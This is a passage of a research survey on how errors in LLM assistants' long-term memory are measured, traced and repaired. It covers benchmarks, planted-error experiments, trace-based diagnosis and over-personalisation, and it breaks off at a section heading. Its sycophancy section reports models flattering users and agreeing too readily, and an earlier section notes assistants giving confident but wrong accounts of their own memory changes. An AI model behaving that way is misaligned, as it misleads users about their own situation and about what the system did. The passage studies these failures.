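All these benchmarks inspect the store after the system has processed a chat or a whole history. *TrustMem* (Yang, Paul and colleagues, 2026) examines each change as it happens. It treats each change as a transition with four parts: the new text, the memory before it, the system's edits, and the memory afterwards. A language model grades each transition for coverage (whether the important new information got in), preservation (whether valid old information survived) and faithfulness (whether the evidence supports what is new).

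This closely resembles reading a version history. In the restaurant example, the August update would fail on coverage if it left out the fish, and on preservation if it deleted an unrelated nut allergy. A later question about fish would not reveal the deletion.

Yang and colleagues built the grader mainly to train a better memory system, which they also call TrustMem. In their tests, 8.08% of its transitions omitted something important, 0.14% corrupted a fact and 0.01% added an unsupported one. The best competing system omitted something important in about 13.5% of transitions, judging from the reported improvement. Omissions, by far the most common error, are also the hardest for a user to notice.

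These rates may not carry over to personal assistants. Much of the material covered subjects such as French literature and Norwegian metal bands, and the error labels came from GPT-4o-mini.

TrustMem was also tested on HaluMem, and Yang and colleagues describe its results as the best yet, but their comparison leaves out MemOS. TrustMem's extraction F1, which combines recall and precision, was 69.5, while Chen and colleagues had reported 79.7 for MemOS on the same version of the test. Despite its better extraction, TrustMem answered about the same share of questions correctly as Zep, at 55.2%. The answering figures may contain an error, because TrustMem's rates of correct, wrong and missing answers add up to only 74% instead of 100%.

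### Diagnosis through questions alone

If a store is unreadable, as Zep's partly was, an evaluator can still question the assistant. *AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users who revealed facts over a series of conversations, and questioned the assistant about the current value of each fact after every period. If the assistant knew all the facts relevant to a piece of advice but still advised badly, this counted as a utilisation failure. If it didn't know a fact, this was a read failure if it had known the fact in the period when the user revealed it, and a write failure if it hadn't.

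The results suggest that this method counts some retrieval failures as write failures. Changing the number of memories retrieved per question should not affect what the system writes, but it mainly changed the rate of write failures. One set-up stored the raw conversation, with no extraction step that could lose anything, yet it had more write failures than a model that kept the whole conversation in its prompt. In both cases the fact was probably in the store, and the assistant failed to find it even when asked directly. Reading the store would have shown whether the fact was there.

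*MemDerive* (2026) uses follow-up questions in a more structured way. It breaks an answer into the facts and intermediate conclusions it depends on, asks about each, and locates the failure at any conclusion that is wrong even though everything it was derived from is right. This works on closed systems and can separate faulty reasoning from missing information. However, it classes a fact as "unretrievable" whenever the system can't return it on request, so it doesn't distinguish a fact the system lost from one it still has but can't find.

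Assistants are also unreliable at reporting how their own memory has changed. Hao and colleagues asked systems about single operations, such as what a correction had changed, and about whole sequences in which a user added, revised and withdrew information. Even systems that handled single operations well had trouble reconstructing the order of a sequence. A user who asks "When did you stop thinking I was vegetarian?" may get a confident but wrong reply, so a reliable version history has to come from the system's records.

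### Simulated users and automatic judges

The right answers are known because the users are simulated, but these users also make themselves unusually clear. HaluMem's chats contain about 11 marked facts each. In *AMemGym*, human checkers gave the simulated users an average score of 99.1% for conveying facts clearly. Real users may hint at a preference or mention it while asking about something else, so recall could be lower in ordinary chats than in these conversations.

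Most benchmarks also replay fixed conversations that the assistant under test took no part in. Cheng and colleagues tested ten memory set-ups on both replayed and live conversations, and nine changed rank between the two. The best set-up in live conversation came fourth on the replay. Some of the changes in rank could be chance, because the test used only 20 simulated users and neighbouring scores were close. Even so, a developer who tuned a system on replayed chats might choose the wrong settings.

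Language models do most of the marking, and their mistakes matter more for diagnosis than for ranking. In *DyadMem*, the automatic judge agreed with human markers on 86.5% of 5,935 answers. It wrongly accepted 403 and wrongly rejected 397, so its errors barely changed the average score. But a developer investigating one answer would have had roughly a one in seven chance of starting from a wrong verdict. The errors were less balanced in *MemLens* (2026), a test of memory for images and text, where the judge accepted wrong answers on 5.4% of the items that a fixed rule could check and rejected right ones on 1.0%.

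The answer key can also be wrong, which can make a correct response count as an error. *LazyMem* (2026) found 19 LoCoMo questions with faulty reference answers and excluded them before working out which steps had caused its system's errors.

Finally, the questions mostly concern facts, and the best response nearly always depends on getting those facts right. *MemEmo* (2026) extends stage-by-stage scoring to emotional information, and *AMemGym* includes requests for advice suited to the user's circumstances, but these tests still reward the assistant for using what it remembers. In *DyadMem*, every question requires at least one stored entry. A system that recommended salmon for the brother who loves lamb could do well on such a benchmark, because no question tests whether it leaves out a memory when it should.

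## Experiments that insert an error or trace one to its origin

Benchmark scores show how often each step fails, but not which step caused a particular wrong answer. To study individual failures, researchers have planted a known error and followed it to the answer, or started from a wrong answer and searched the records for its cause. Jiang and colleagues used both methods in November 2026 with MemDoctor, a system that diagnoses and repairs its own memory. MemTrace, which Deng and colleagues released in May 2026, searches a full execution trace for the faulty operation.

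### Where one assistant's failures began

Jiang and colleagues first studied failures that arose naturally. A small open model, Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters, stored conversations containing text and photos, then answered 1,711 questions about them and got 467 wrong. They replaced each step's output with a correct version and checked whether the answer became right, which let them trace 394 of the failures to a source. Of these, 34% began in retrieval, 18% in extraction, 10% in updating and 38% in answering, which in their scheme includes prompt assembly.

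Each traced failure was assigned to its earliest faulty step, which was retrieval or answering in 72% of them. Because no earlier step had failed in these cases, the store already held the needed facts. A user reading a complete list of entries would have found nothing to correct, though she could have ruled out extraction and updating as the cause.

Replacing a step's output shows whether repairing that step would be enough to fix an error, but other steps may also have gone wrong. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) applies a similar method to whole sets of questions, substituting first a perfect search and then a perfect context. It uses the resulting gains in accuracy to identify a candidate step, not to measure exactly how much each step contributed to the errors.

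### Planting an error and following it

When researchers insert an error themselves, they know where it began. Jiang and colleagues did this with a larger, 30-billion-parameter version of the same model. They chose questions that the system answered correctly and whose evidence came from at most three turns of the conversation, then damaged one step at a time.

For extraction, a model edited the entries from those turns, either removing the needed fact (an omission) or replacing it with a plausible wrong value (a distortion). In one omission, the model replaced "20–40%" with "a significant amount" in a claim about how much a well-placed warehouse can cut delivery times. For updating, the edit removed a fact from an entry that the system had just merged with another. For retrieval, the researchers changed the ranking but not the stored entries. They either pushed the right entries below the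 cut-off (a miss) or moved two similar but unhelpful entries to the top (a distraction).

They kept an edit to the store only if the question could be answered from the original entries but not from the edited ones, and other questions about the same turns could still be answered. The system then processed the rest of the conversation with the error in place, so that later merges could spread or repair it.

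Each edited store had a matching control edit, which went through the same replay. Over *n* questions, with *c* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the effect of the error is

excess failure rate = (1/*n*) Σ [*c*(control) − *c*(error)].

| Planted error | Cases | Wrong after error | Wrong after control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 130 | 28% | 3% | 25 points |
| Distortion | 133 | 45% | 2% | 43 points |
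| Photo details lost | 12 | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| Photo misdescribed | 12 | 33% | 0% | 33 points |
| Fact lost in updating | 11 | 45% | 0% | 45 points |
| Retrieval miss | 289 | 45% | no control | – |
| Retrieval distraction | 320 | 8% | 8% | 0 points |

The photo and updating results come from too few cases to say much. For updating, the 95% interval runs from 17 to 80 points.

Distortions did more damage than omissions. One possible reason is that this system fetched more entries when it found no evidence to cite, and an entry with a wrong value looks like evidence. Both errors did much less damage when another entry in memory contained the same fact. A distortion raised the failure rate by 68 points without such a duplicate and by 10 points with one. For omissions, the figures were 59 and 5 points.

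The researchers also checked whether the planted errors had caused the wrong answers. Across all the experiments, 267 answers were wrong after an error was planted. Restoring only the planted fact, or the original ranking, fixed 209 of them, and 3 stayed wrong after the repair. The other 55, about a fifth of the total, were chance changes or also occurred with the control edit. Without these checks, they would have been attributed to the planted errors, which probably did not cause them.

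These experiments measure how much harm an error does once it exists. They don't show how common each error is, because the researchers chose how many to insert and discarded edits that were too weak to remove the fact.

### Why a cited memory can mislead

The system had to quote a sentence from memory to support each answer. When a distortion led to a wrong answer, the quoted record contained the altered material 97% of the time. The quotation usually pointed to the right record to inspect, but it could not show how the wrong value got there.

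Suppose a user says she is allergic to peanuts, and an assistant recommends a peanut curry, citing the memory entry "is allergic to walnuts". The extraction step may have recorded her allergy incorrectly, or a later update may have merged it with her sister's. Either error would leave the same entry and the same citation. Someone who knows only that the answer agrees with the cited entry might conclude that memory worked and, if told the answer is wrong, might blame the model for misusing good evidence.

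The user is in a better position because she knows her own allergy and can see that the entry is wrong.

Omissions are harder to spot in a citation. The damaged record appeared in 62% of the wrong answers that followed an omission, but such a record may contain nothing false. A user who reads that a warehouse can save "a significant amount" of time may not remember that the assistant once gave a figure.

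Evidence of an error can also disappear during the conversation. By the end, 80% of the distortions and 65% of the omissions were still detectable in the affected records. Later merges had repaired some of the others.

### Checking backwards from the answer

Jiang and colleagues first showed a model the whole record of each failure and asked which step to repair. In 74% of 215 cases, it chose the answering step. Repairs based on its diagnoses fixed 32% of the failures on questions that weren't yes-or-no, while answering again with step-by-step analysis fixed 31%.

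MemDoctor instead has the model list up to four facts that the question requires, then look for them one step at a time:

1. **Answering.** Are the facts in the entries that the model received? If they are, but lead to a different answer, the fault is in answering. If they support the answer given, the system reports no error.
2. **Retrieval.** Are the missing facts in entries that ranked too low to reach the model, down to 50th place? If so, retrieval missed them.
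3. **Updating.** Did an earlier version of an entry contain them? If so, an update lost them.
4. **Extraction.** If no version states the facts correctly, the fault is in extraction, and the system rewrites the entry from the original conversation.

At each step, the model must cite the words or image that support its claim, and the system checks that they are there. In the warehouse case, the model's own review found nothing wrong because the answer matched the entry. The separate check found that the entry omitted how much time the location saved, traced the gap to extraction, and recovered the figure from the original message.

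The researchers tested this method on 247 failures caused by planted errors. They allowed the model up to five attempts at each case and told it whenever its answer was still wrong. MemDoctor identified the right step in 67% of cases and recovered the right answer in 62%. The 67% is a generous measure of diagnosis because a case counted if any attempt identified the right step, and there were only four steps to choose from. About half the cases were retrieval misses, the easiest of the three common error types to locate.

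| Planted error | Right step named | Right answer recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval miss | 71% | 69% |
| Omission | 68% | 30% |
| Distortion | 57% | 67% |

The results for omissions show that finding the faulty step may not be enough to repair it. With distortions, the system sometimes recovered the right answer without ever naming the faulty step.

When the model was not told that the answer was wrong, it found no error in two-thirds of the distortion cases. The altered entry supported the altered answer, so the first check passed. Even with feedback, the model mostly attributed the error to the answering stage, and extraction became its most common diagnosis only on the fifth attempt.

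In normal use, nobody tells the system which answers are wrong, so MemDoctor checks them all. On the 1,711 questions, this corrected 94 of the 467 wrong answers but made 44 of the 1,244 right ones wrong, raising accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%. A user's complaint would help the system identify which answers to check.

Searching for a missing fact doesn't suit some questions. If a user asks how much she spent on three trips, there may be no entry that states the total. In 81% of failures on questions that required counting or adding across conversations, the model listed the total as the missing fact. Most of these diagnoses attributed the failure to extraction, although the conversations never contained a total to extract.

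A good part of the gain also seems to come from making a second attempt, and it is unclear how much comes from finding the faulty step. Jiang and colleagues added MemDoctor to two other memory systems and compared it with Reflexion, a method that rewrites the search and answers again without locating a fault. On the MemLens benchmark, MemDoctor raised scores by 7.7 points on one system and 4.1 on the other, while Reflexion raised them by 4.6 and 2.1. On Mem-Gallery, the source of the 1,711 questions, MemDoctor did slightly better than Reflexion on one system and slightly worse on the other.

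### Errors that spread to other entries

A wrong entry can affect more than one answer. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) traces a customer-support failure to an update that changed the meaning of a summary. The researchers then followed the update's effects and found 21 affected items, including five memories and four final answers.

An entry derived from a faulty one can preserve the error after the user corrects the original, as a duplicate can. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) compared correcting only the original entry with also repairing the memories derived from it. When the correction came after a 20-step delay, correcting only the original left 0.22 more errors per test episode with one model and 0.14 more with another. The study used only 25 episodes, and the interval for the 0.22 figure runs from 0.04 to 0.40.

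An error may also stay in memory without showing in ordinary conversation, so one good reply after a correction is weak evidence that the error is gone. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) therefore looks for a planted error in four places: the stored memory, the assistant's natural replies, its replies to questions aimed at the error, and the probabilities the model gives to matched right and wrong answers.

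### Searching the full trace

The main version of MemTrace works forwards from the original messages, whereas MemDoctor works backwards. Deng and colleagues add recording code to a memory system to produce a graph. Its nodes are operations and variables, and its links show how information flows between them. In the seafood example, one path would run from the August message to the extraction call, then to the new entry, and then to the update that discarded it. The graphs averaged about 2,260 nodes, too many to read one by one.

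To investigate a wrong answer, MemTrace searches the conversation for messages related to the question and its correct answer. It starts a list with up to eight of these messages and the question. A language model then inspects the operations that used the earliest item on the list. If those operations worked properly, it adds their relevant outputs to the list and continues until it finds the earliest decisive fault or reaches its step limit.

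A cheaper variant drops the links and turns the operations into a text log, which the model searches by keyword.

To test both, the researchers built MemTraceBench from four systems:

- a long-context system, which keeps as much recent conversation as fits in the prompt;
- RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), which stores and searches raw passages;
- Mem0, which extracts and revises short facts;
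- EverMemOS, which has a more elaborate search.

Three annotators examined each failure until they had 40 from every system, or 160 in all. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 doing the diagnosis, the results were:

| System | Graph: error type | Graph: operation | Text log: error type | Text log: operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | 20% | 20% | 8% | 8% |
| RAG | 73% | 66% | 88% | 88% |
| Mem0 | 70% | 59% | 60% | 55% |
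| EverMemOS | 55% | 8% | 60% | 35% |
| All | 54% | 38% | 54% | 46% |

The error type is roughly the step at fault, such as extraction or retrieval, and the operation is the exact call that failed. A model that read the latest 600,000 tokens of the log in one go named the error type almost as often as MemTrace, in 52% of cases, but found the operation in only 19%. MemTrace therefore helps mainly in finding the operation.

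The text search tended to focus on the end of the log, where retrieval and answering take place. This worked well for RAG, which has no extraction step. Following the graph worked better for Mem0, where more failures began while the system was writing memory. MemDoctor's first version was also biased towards late steps, and a person who starts from the final prompt could easily have the same bias.

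The graph search used an average of 1.88 million tokens and 4.1 minutes per failure. The text search used about 300,000 tokens and one minute. A developer could run either on selected complaints, but checking every answer this way would be expensive.

When Deng and colleagues supplied provenance, meaning the messages that contained the evidence, the graph search found the faulty operation in 54% of cases instead of 44% and used over a third fewer tokens. Adding a short description of the memory system raised the success rate to 58%. These results exclude the long-context system.

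### Using a diagnosis to repair the system

Deng and colleagues then used MemTrace to improve Mem0. They ran it on three long conversations, traced the wrong answers, and had a model rewrite the prompts involved in each faulty operation. Accuracy on seven other conversations rose from 59.08% to 66.70%. Without the tracing, the same process reduced it to 44.73%.

The comparison shows that changing prompts blindly can do damage, but it may overstate how much accurate diagnosis helps. Without tracing, the model had to rewrite the prompts for extraction, updating and answering, though it saw only the answering step. Some of the damage might have been avoided by choosing one operation at random and showing the model its inputs and outputs.

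The traces also revealed errors that would be hard to notice on a memory page. One entry recorded that the user had a new tennis racket from a sports shop downtown. An update replaced it with a note that the user was working on their tennis "with a new racket". The new entry was true and looked reasonable, but the assistant could no longer say where the racket came from. Another update changed the date of an artwork from August to October. These examples come from a model-written report based on MemTrace's imperfect diagnoses, so they are better evidence of how entries can go wrong than of how often this happens.

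### Knowing the right answer

MemTrace needs the correct answer to begin its search. Users often know the answer because the question concerns their own lives, but they normally have no trace. Developers, who have the trace, may not know the correct answer, such as whether the user eats fish. In the initial search, Deng and colleagues found 70% of the relevant messages using the question and the correct answer, compared with 62% using the question and the system's wrong answer and 60% using the question alone. A complaint that says "I told you in August that I eat fish" would give a developer the answer and a good place to start.

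Faulty answer keys were a problem here too. While collecting their 160 failures, the annotators set aside 67 cases with faulty questions or reference answers, and three in which the automatic judge had rejected an acceptable answer. Almost a third of the apparent failures they examined were not failures of the memory system. The annotators also found the remaining cases difficult, and pairs of annotators initially disagreed on 3% to 46% of the cases they shared.

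*MemAudit* (2026) checks whether the full conversation contains enough evidence before attributing an error to memory, since the user may never have given the information. If it doesn't, the next check is whether the assistant failed to raise the subject or the simulated user failed to elaborate. Neither is a memory fault, though the user may experience both as forgetfulness.

### Why studies disagree about where errors begin

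Some studies report errors as a share of failures and others as a share of all questions. Converting the figures from Jiang and colleagues to a share of all 1,711 questions allows a rough comparison:

| Study | Extraction and updating | Retrieval | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, one system | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| *EvalMem*, seven systems | 8% | 22% | 7% |
| Yuan and colleagues, nine set-ups | included in retrieval | 11–46% | 4–10% |
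| Cheng and colleagues, notes kept in the prompt | 29% | 24% | 12% |

The generation figures are fairly close, even though the models and questions were different. Most of the disagreement is about whether the fact was missing from the store or the system failed to find it.

The systems make different errors partly because they work differently. RAG can't lose a fact in extraction because it has no extraction step. EverMemOS has one, but Deng and colleagues found that it rarely failed. Mem0 had a wider range of errors because it also revises its entries. Garg and colleagues found that keeping conversations word for word avoided losing details in summaries, but made it harder to find all the facts when they were scattered across conversations.

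The same visible mistake can have different causes. When a user's favourite hat changes from a fedora to a baseball cap, the memory system A-Mem saves a new note and keeps the old one. Jiang and colleagues found that A-Mem gave the old value in 9 of its 20 failures on changed facts. They attributed these answers, which look like updating errors, to retrieval missing the newer note. *StreamMemBench* (2026) found that MemOS often used a correction immediately but then failed to apply it to the next task. Inspection of some of these cases suggested that many were not simply failures to save the correction.

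The choice of questions also affects which stage appears to be at fault. In the tests by Garg and colleagues, summaries were the main problem when a fact depended on a condition, such as a person drawing maps only after a negotiation. Retrieval was the main problem when an answer needed several separate facts, such as all the hats a user might pack for a trip. HaluMem and DyadMem found large losses in extraction partly because they counted every fact the system should have stored, including many that weren't needed to answer any question.

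More of the difference comes from how each study classified errors. Yuan and colleagues counted facts missing from the store as retrieval errors, while *EvalMem* counted facts ranked too low and allowed several labels per answer. Jiang and colleagues attributed each error to the earliest faulty step, so more errors are attributed to extraction when several steps fail. The retrieval figure from Cheng and colleagues comes from a system with no separate search and covers facts the assistant could no longer state.

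A system that passes fewer entries to the model will miss more facts. Yuan and colleagues retrieved five items, Jiang and colleagues normally up to six, and Deng and colleagues ten. A fact ranked eighth would therefore count as a retrieval error in the first two studies but not in the third. *Mem2ActBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can use remembered details in tool calls, found that retrieval misses remained the largest category of error even in strong systems, while failures to use retrieved evidence became more common.

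A developer can test the effect of a limit on the number of retrieved memories by raising it. When Garg and colleagues did this, accuracy improved on tasks where retrieval errors were common, but barely changed where summaries had already lost the necessary detail.

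## Tests of how memories placed in the prompt change the answer

A developer can bypass extraction and retrieval by writing memories directly into the prompt. If the answer is still wrong, the cause must be in prompt assembly or generation. Researchers have used this method mainly to study over-personalisation, which most memory benchmarks do not test.

### The same question with different memories

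In the basic design, a model answers questions with helpful memories, with irrelevant ones, and with none. In the earlier example, a user who eats fish asked what to cook for her brother, who loves lamb, and the assistant suggested salmon. If it suggests roast lamb without "eats fish" in the prompt, and the difference holds up over repeated runs, the memory caused the salmon suggestion.

Adding a memory also makes the prompt longer, which can change an answer by itself. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, therefore put the same unrelated material *F* in both prompts. They measure the effect of a memory *m* on a question *q* as

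effect(*m*, *q*) = score(*q*, *F* with *m* at position *p*) − score(*q*, *F*).

The result is positive if the memory helped and negative if it did harm. Another control uses memories from a different test case, so the prompt is still personal but the memories are usually unrelated to the question.

Comparing an answer with the no-memory answer can also be misleading. Feng and colleagues tested whether assistants act on users' known preferences, and passed an answer only if it took the preference into account in a way that the no-memory answer did not. A suitable answer for a vegetarian user could therefore fail if the assistant would have suggested a vegetarian dish without the memory.

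### Memories carried into unrelated subjects

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from late 2025 on 500 cases, each with 4 to 16 invented memories. In 200 cases, a memory from one part of the user's life could leak into the answer to a question about another. In another 200, a stored belief could sway an answer that should have been objective. The remaining 100 checked whether the model used memories that did help, so that a model couldn't do well by ignoring every memory.

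For the first two groups, each model answered each case three times and failed it if any answer was bad. The table also gives the failure rate for a single answer, which is closer to what a user would experience.

| Model | Leak: one answer | Leak: any of three | Swayed by belief: one answer | Swayed by belief: any of three | Helpful memory not fully used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 4% | 36% | 59% | 23% |
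| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 18% | 76% | 87.5% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 13% | 69.5% | 88% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5% | 59.5% | 95.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Median of 18 models | 28% | 53% | 87% | 98% | 16.5% |

These rates describe hard cases, because an automated search looked for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and the researchers kept those that also made other models fail. The automatic judge was also strict about leaks. In a check of 52 answers, a human agreed with only 68% of the failures it had flagged.

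The controls show that the content of the memories mattered. When Pulipaka and colleagues swapped memories between cases, leak failures fell from 4–59.5%, depending on the model, to 2–20%, and failures involving beliefs fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. The models mostly went wrong when a memory had some misleading connection with the question, such as a shared theme or phrase, so they were evidently not repeating whatever they found in the prompt. Models commonly applied the user's traits to somebody else, as in the salmon suggestion, and they failed 45% of the cases testing this on average.

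Even without memories in the prompt, five models still failed about 30% of the time on the questions about beliefs. The judge could see the stored beliefs but the models couldn't, so it may have marked some accidental agreement as a failure.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* uses a simpler task. In its benchmark, RPEval, a model receives a question and a preference, and must decide whether to ignore the preference, take it into account or let it determine the answer. People correctly ignored an irrelevant preference 86% of the time. The four models tested did so between 6% and 38% of the time, although they were instructed to judge whether each preference applied. They were much better at recognising when a preference should determine the answer. GPT-5 got 82% of those cases right, but only 12% of those with an irrelevant preference.

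The paper concludes that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. But its results don't show a clear trend, because the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, had the lowest score on this task. In PersistBench, GPT-5.2 had the fewest leaks of all 18 models.

OP-Bench, by Hu and colleagues, tests complete memory systems, so some of the errors may come from retrieval. The same models scored 26% to 61% lower with memory than without it. The systems often fetched entries that had little to do with the question. A stricter search would exclude many of those, but it would help less with the baiting questions, where the fetched entries were close in meaning to the question but still should not have affected the answer.

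A model can also draw a false conclusion from a relevant fact. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave 12 models a few facts about each of 150 invented users. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the personalised claims in the answers went beyond what those facts supported. For example, an assistant that knows only that a user has two cats might assume the user lives alone and recommend a holiday on that basis. Checking the entry about the cats would not reveal the mistake, because the entry is correct.

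### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and Penn State, studied how sycophancy changes with real users' histories. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions, asking 90 each on average.

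The researchers then chose ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong. The researchers rewrote the posts as questions that any student might ask. Five models answered each question without context, with a participant's full conversation history, and with a memory profile that a model had extracted from that history. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

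| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

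For three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversation it came from. This may be partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, while the full conversations did not. Jain and colleagues think the instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user. Separating the two effects would require testing the profile without the instruction and the instruction without the profile.

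Sycophancy also rose when the researchers replaced the participants' conversations with unrelated synthetic ones of the same length, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. For these models, some of the increase with real conversations was probably unrelated to what the participants had said. The Llama figures are the least certain, because the researchers had to discard many contexts that made the model write nonsense.

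A second experiment tested whether two of the models slanted explanations of political topics towards a participant's views. Participants rated how closely each explanation matched their politics on a four-point scale. Conversation history made no significant difference on average, but the match was closer when the model could infer the participant's views accurately. Each extra point of accuracy on a five-point scale was associated with a rise in the match rating of 0.20 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini. This kind of sycophancy depends on the information the model has about the user, whereas agreement in the advice questions did not vary significantly with how well the model understood the participant's personality.

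The effect of personalisation also varies with the setting. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models on advice, moral judgement and debate. It found that personalisation made the models more emotionally aligned with users, but its effect on their independence of judgement depended on the model's role.

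### Order, number, dates and wording

Few published experiments hold the selected memories fixed and vary only how the prompt presents them.

The clearest evidence concerns a memory's position in the prompt. When Yang, Yan and colleagues moved a memory, the answer changed in 8 of 12 pilot cases. In 10% of cases in a larger run, the move changed the verdict on whether the memory helped, hurt or made no difference. Within a session, repeated runs of the same prompt gave the same result for all 1,157 pairs of memory and question, so chance is unlikely to explain the changes. However, these memories were records of web pages, typically thousands of tokens long. Order may matter less in a list of ten short facts about a user.

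The effect of the number of memories is harder to study, because adding memories also changes what the prompt says. In RPEval, GPT-5 correctly ignored a single irrelevant preference 12% of the time, but never ignored all of them when it received three to eight. A model has more chances to make a mistake when it must judge more preferences, so results like this may not mean that several preferences are harder to handle than one, as the paper argues. When each preference is counted separately, GPT-5 correctly ignored 26% of the preferences in these groups, and the other three models also did better than they had with single preferences.

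The wording of a memory can matter even when the facts stay the same. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) compared notes such as "The user works at Corvida" and "The user is working at Corvida", the second of which suggests that the job may be temporary. GLM-5.2 acted on the note without checking with the user in 64% of cases with "works" and 40% with "is working". Gemini 3 Flash showed a smaller difference in the same direction, one model showed the reverse, and others showed no difference.

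Dates may help models avoid using expired facts, but their effect is uncertain. In one of the study's tasks, models used at least 59 of 60 facts whose stated end month had already passed. In another, models declined to use expired facts, but there they saw the date of the note and the current date, and could answer "unknown". The tasks differed in five ways, so the dates may not explain the different results.

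Layout seems to matter less, at least for factual questions. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) rewrote retrieved documents as paraphrases, bullet lists and compressed text. Accuracy changed by no more than a few points as long as the rewritten text still contained the answer. *MemMachine* (2026) reports a 2% gain from marking the boundaries between retrieved messages more clearly. Personal advice may depend more on layout because it often has to combine many facts. *PRAGMA* (2026) describes cases in which a standard search found all the evidence but the answer left much of it out, while memory systems often gave fuller answers from fewer, more structured entries. Those prompts differed in content as well as structure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layout.

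*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested instructions about memory more directly. In the study, 87 people compared answers written with and without nine of their own memories. The answers were to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, and the prompts varied in how strongly they encouraged the model to use the memories.

| Instruction | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
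|---|---|---|---|
| Use memory only if it would clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memory where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memory whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

People liked personalised answers less as the instruction became more insistent. The differences are modest for a study with 821 judgements, and the researchers had selected questions for which memory changed the answer substantially. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they made the same choice only 68% of the time. Still, the results suggest that the same kind of memory list can produce better or worse answers depending on a one-sentence instruction that the user normally doesn't see.

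None of these experiments compares a memory worded as a fact, such as "is vegetarian", with the same memory worded as an instruction, such as "suggest vegetarian food". The wording could matter for the brother's dinner, because the instruction seems to cover every meal, while the fact describes only the user.

Most error classification schemes have no separate category for assembly, so they count assembly faults under retrieval or generation. Even under the fault rule, an error counts as a generation fault if the right entry is in the prompt but placed where the model fails to use it. None of the four studies compared in the previous section gives a separate figure for assembly, so they don't show how many errors a developer could fix by reordering the prompt or rewriting one instruction.

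A developer with the final prompt can keep the selected memories fixed, try several orders and instructions, and run each version many times alongside the original. If the answer is usually right in other arrangements, changing the code that assembles the prompt is a sensible repair. If it stays wrong in all of them, the model is the more likely cause.

### Repairing an answer when every entry is true

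The user who gets a salmon recipe for her brother has no false entry to correct. Deleting "eats fish" might make the assistant suggest roast lamb again, but it could then recommend vegetable pasta the next time she asks about a seafood restaurant.

PersistBench shows the same trade-off on a larger scale. Pulipaka and colleagues tried withholding memories that were not close enough in meaning to the question. Their strictest setting reduced leaks from 50% to zero and failures involving beliefs from 88% to 14%, but it raised failures on questions that needed a memory from 20% to 97%. When a second model chose the memories instead, the changes were smaller. Leaks fell to 31%, failures on questions that needed a memory rose from 19% to 27%, and failures involving beliefs hardly changed.

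Instead of deleting the entry, the user could add a condition, such as "Eats fish. Use this only for meals I will eat myself." The closest evidence on whether this works comes from general instructions written by developers, and it is mixed. In RPEval, a reminder to judge relevance made almost no difference on the benchmark's own questions, but on failures from a commercial assistant, it reduced the share of preferences handled correctly from 55% to 24%. Hu and colleagues found that reminders and similar methods improved OP-Bench scores by up to 20%, but some lowered scores on ordinary memory questions by up to 8.5%.

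In PersistBench, telling models to ignore memories by default reduced leaks but also suppressed useful personalisation. A more detailed, automatically optimised prompt better balanced preventing leaks with keeping useful personalisation. It told the model to distinguish directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant memories, and not to treat the user's beliefs as facts.

The most successful method in RPEval is based on why the user phrased the question as they did. For each way of using a preference, a model generates the question the user would have asked if they had wanted that. It ranks the options by how closely the generated question matches the real one and again by how plausible each option is for this user, then picks the one with the best combined rank. If the woman had wanted a dish to suit her own diet, she probably wouldn't have mentioned that her brother loves lamb.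 On the commercial assistant's failures, this method handled 83% of preferences correctly.

A condition written by the user may work better than a general reminder because it specifies when the memory applies, though none of these studies tested this. The condition would also have to remain in the entry after later updates, and memory systems often drop qualifying phrases. When Panthi and colleagues gave Mem0 128 statements containing "for now", it removed the phrase from 91 of the resulting notes. It removed "at the moment" from 104 of another 128. A user who adds a condition should therefore check after a few weeks that the entry still contains it. She should also test it with a question where the memory applies, such as what to cook for her brother, and one where it doesn't, such as what to order for herself.

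## Studies of people judging and editing what an assistant remembers

A user who limits the memory entry "eats fish" to her own meals can tell at once whether the next suggestion suits her brother, but a developer with a full execution trace can't, because the trace doesn't record what her brother likes or whether she wanted her diet mentioned. Studies with real people can collect those judgements. They can also test whether entries drawn from ordinary chats are sound, and show what people do when they can see those entries.

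### Entries drawn from real conversations

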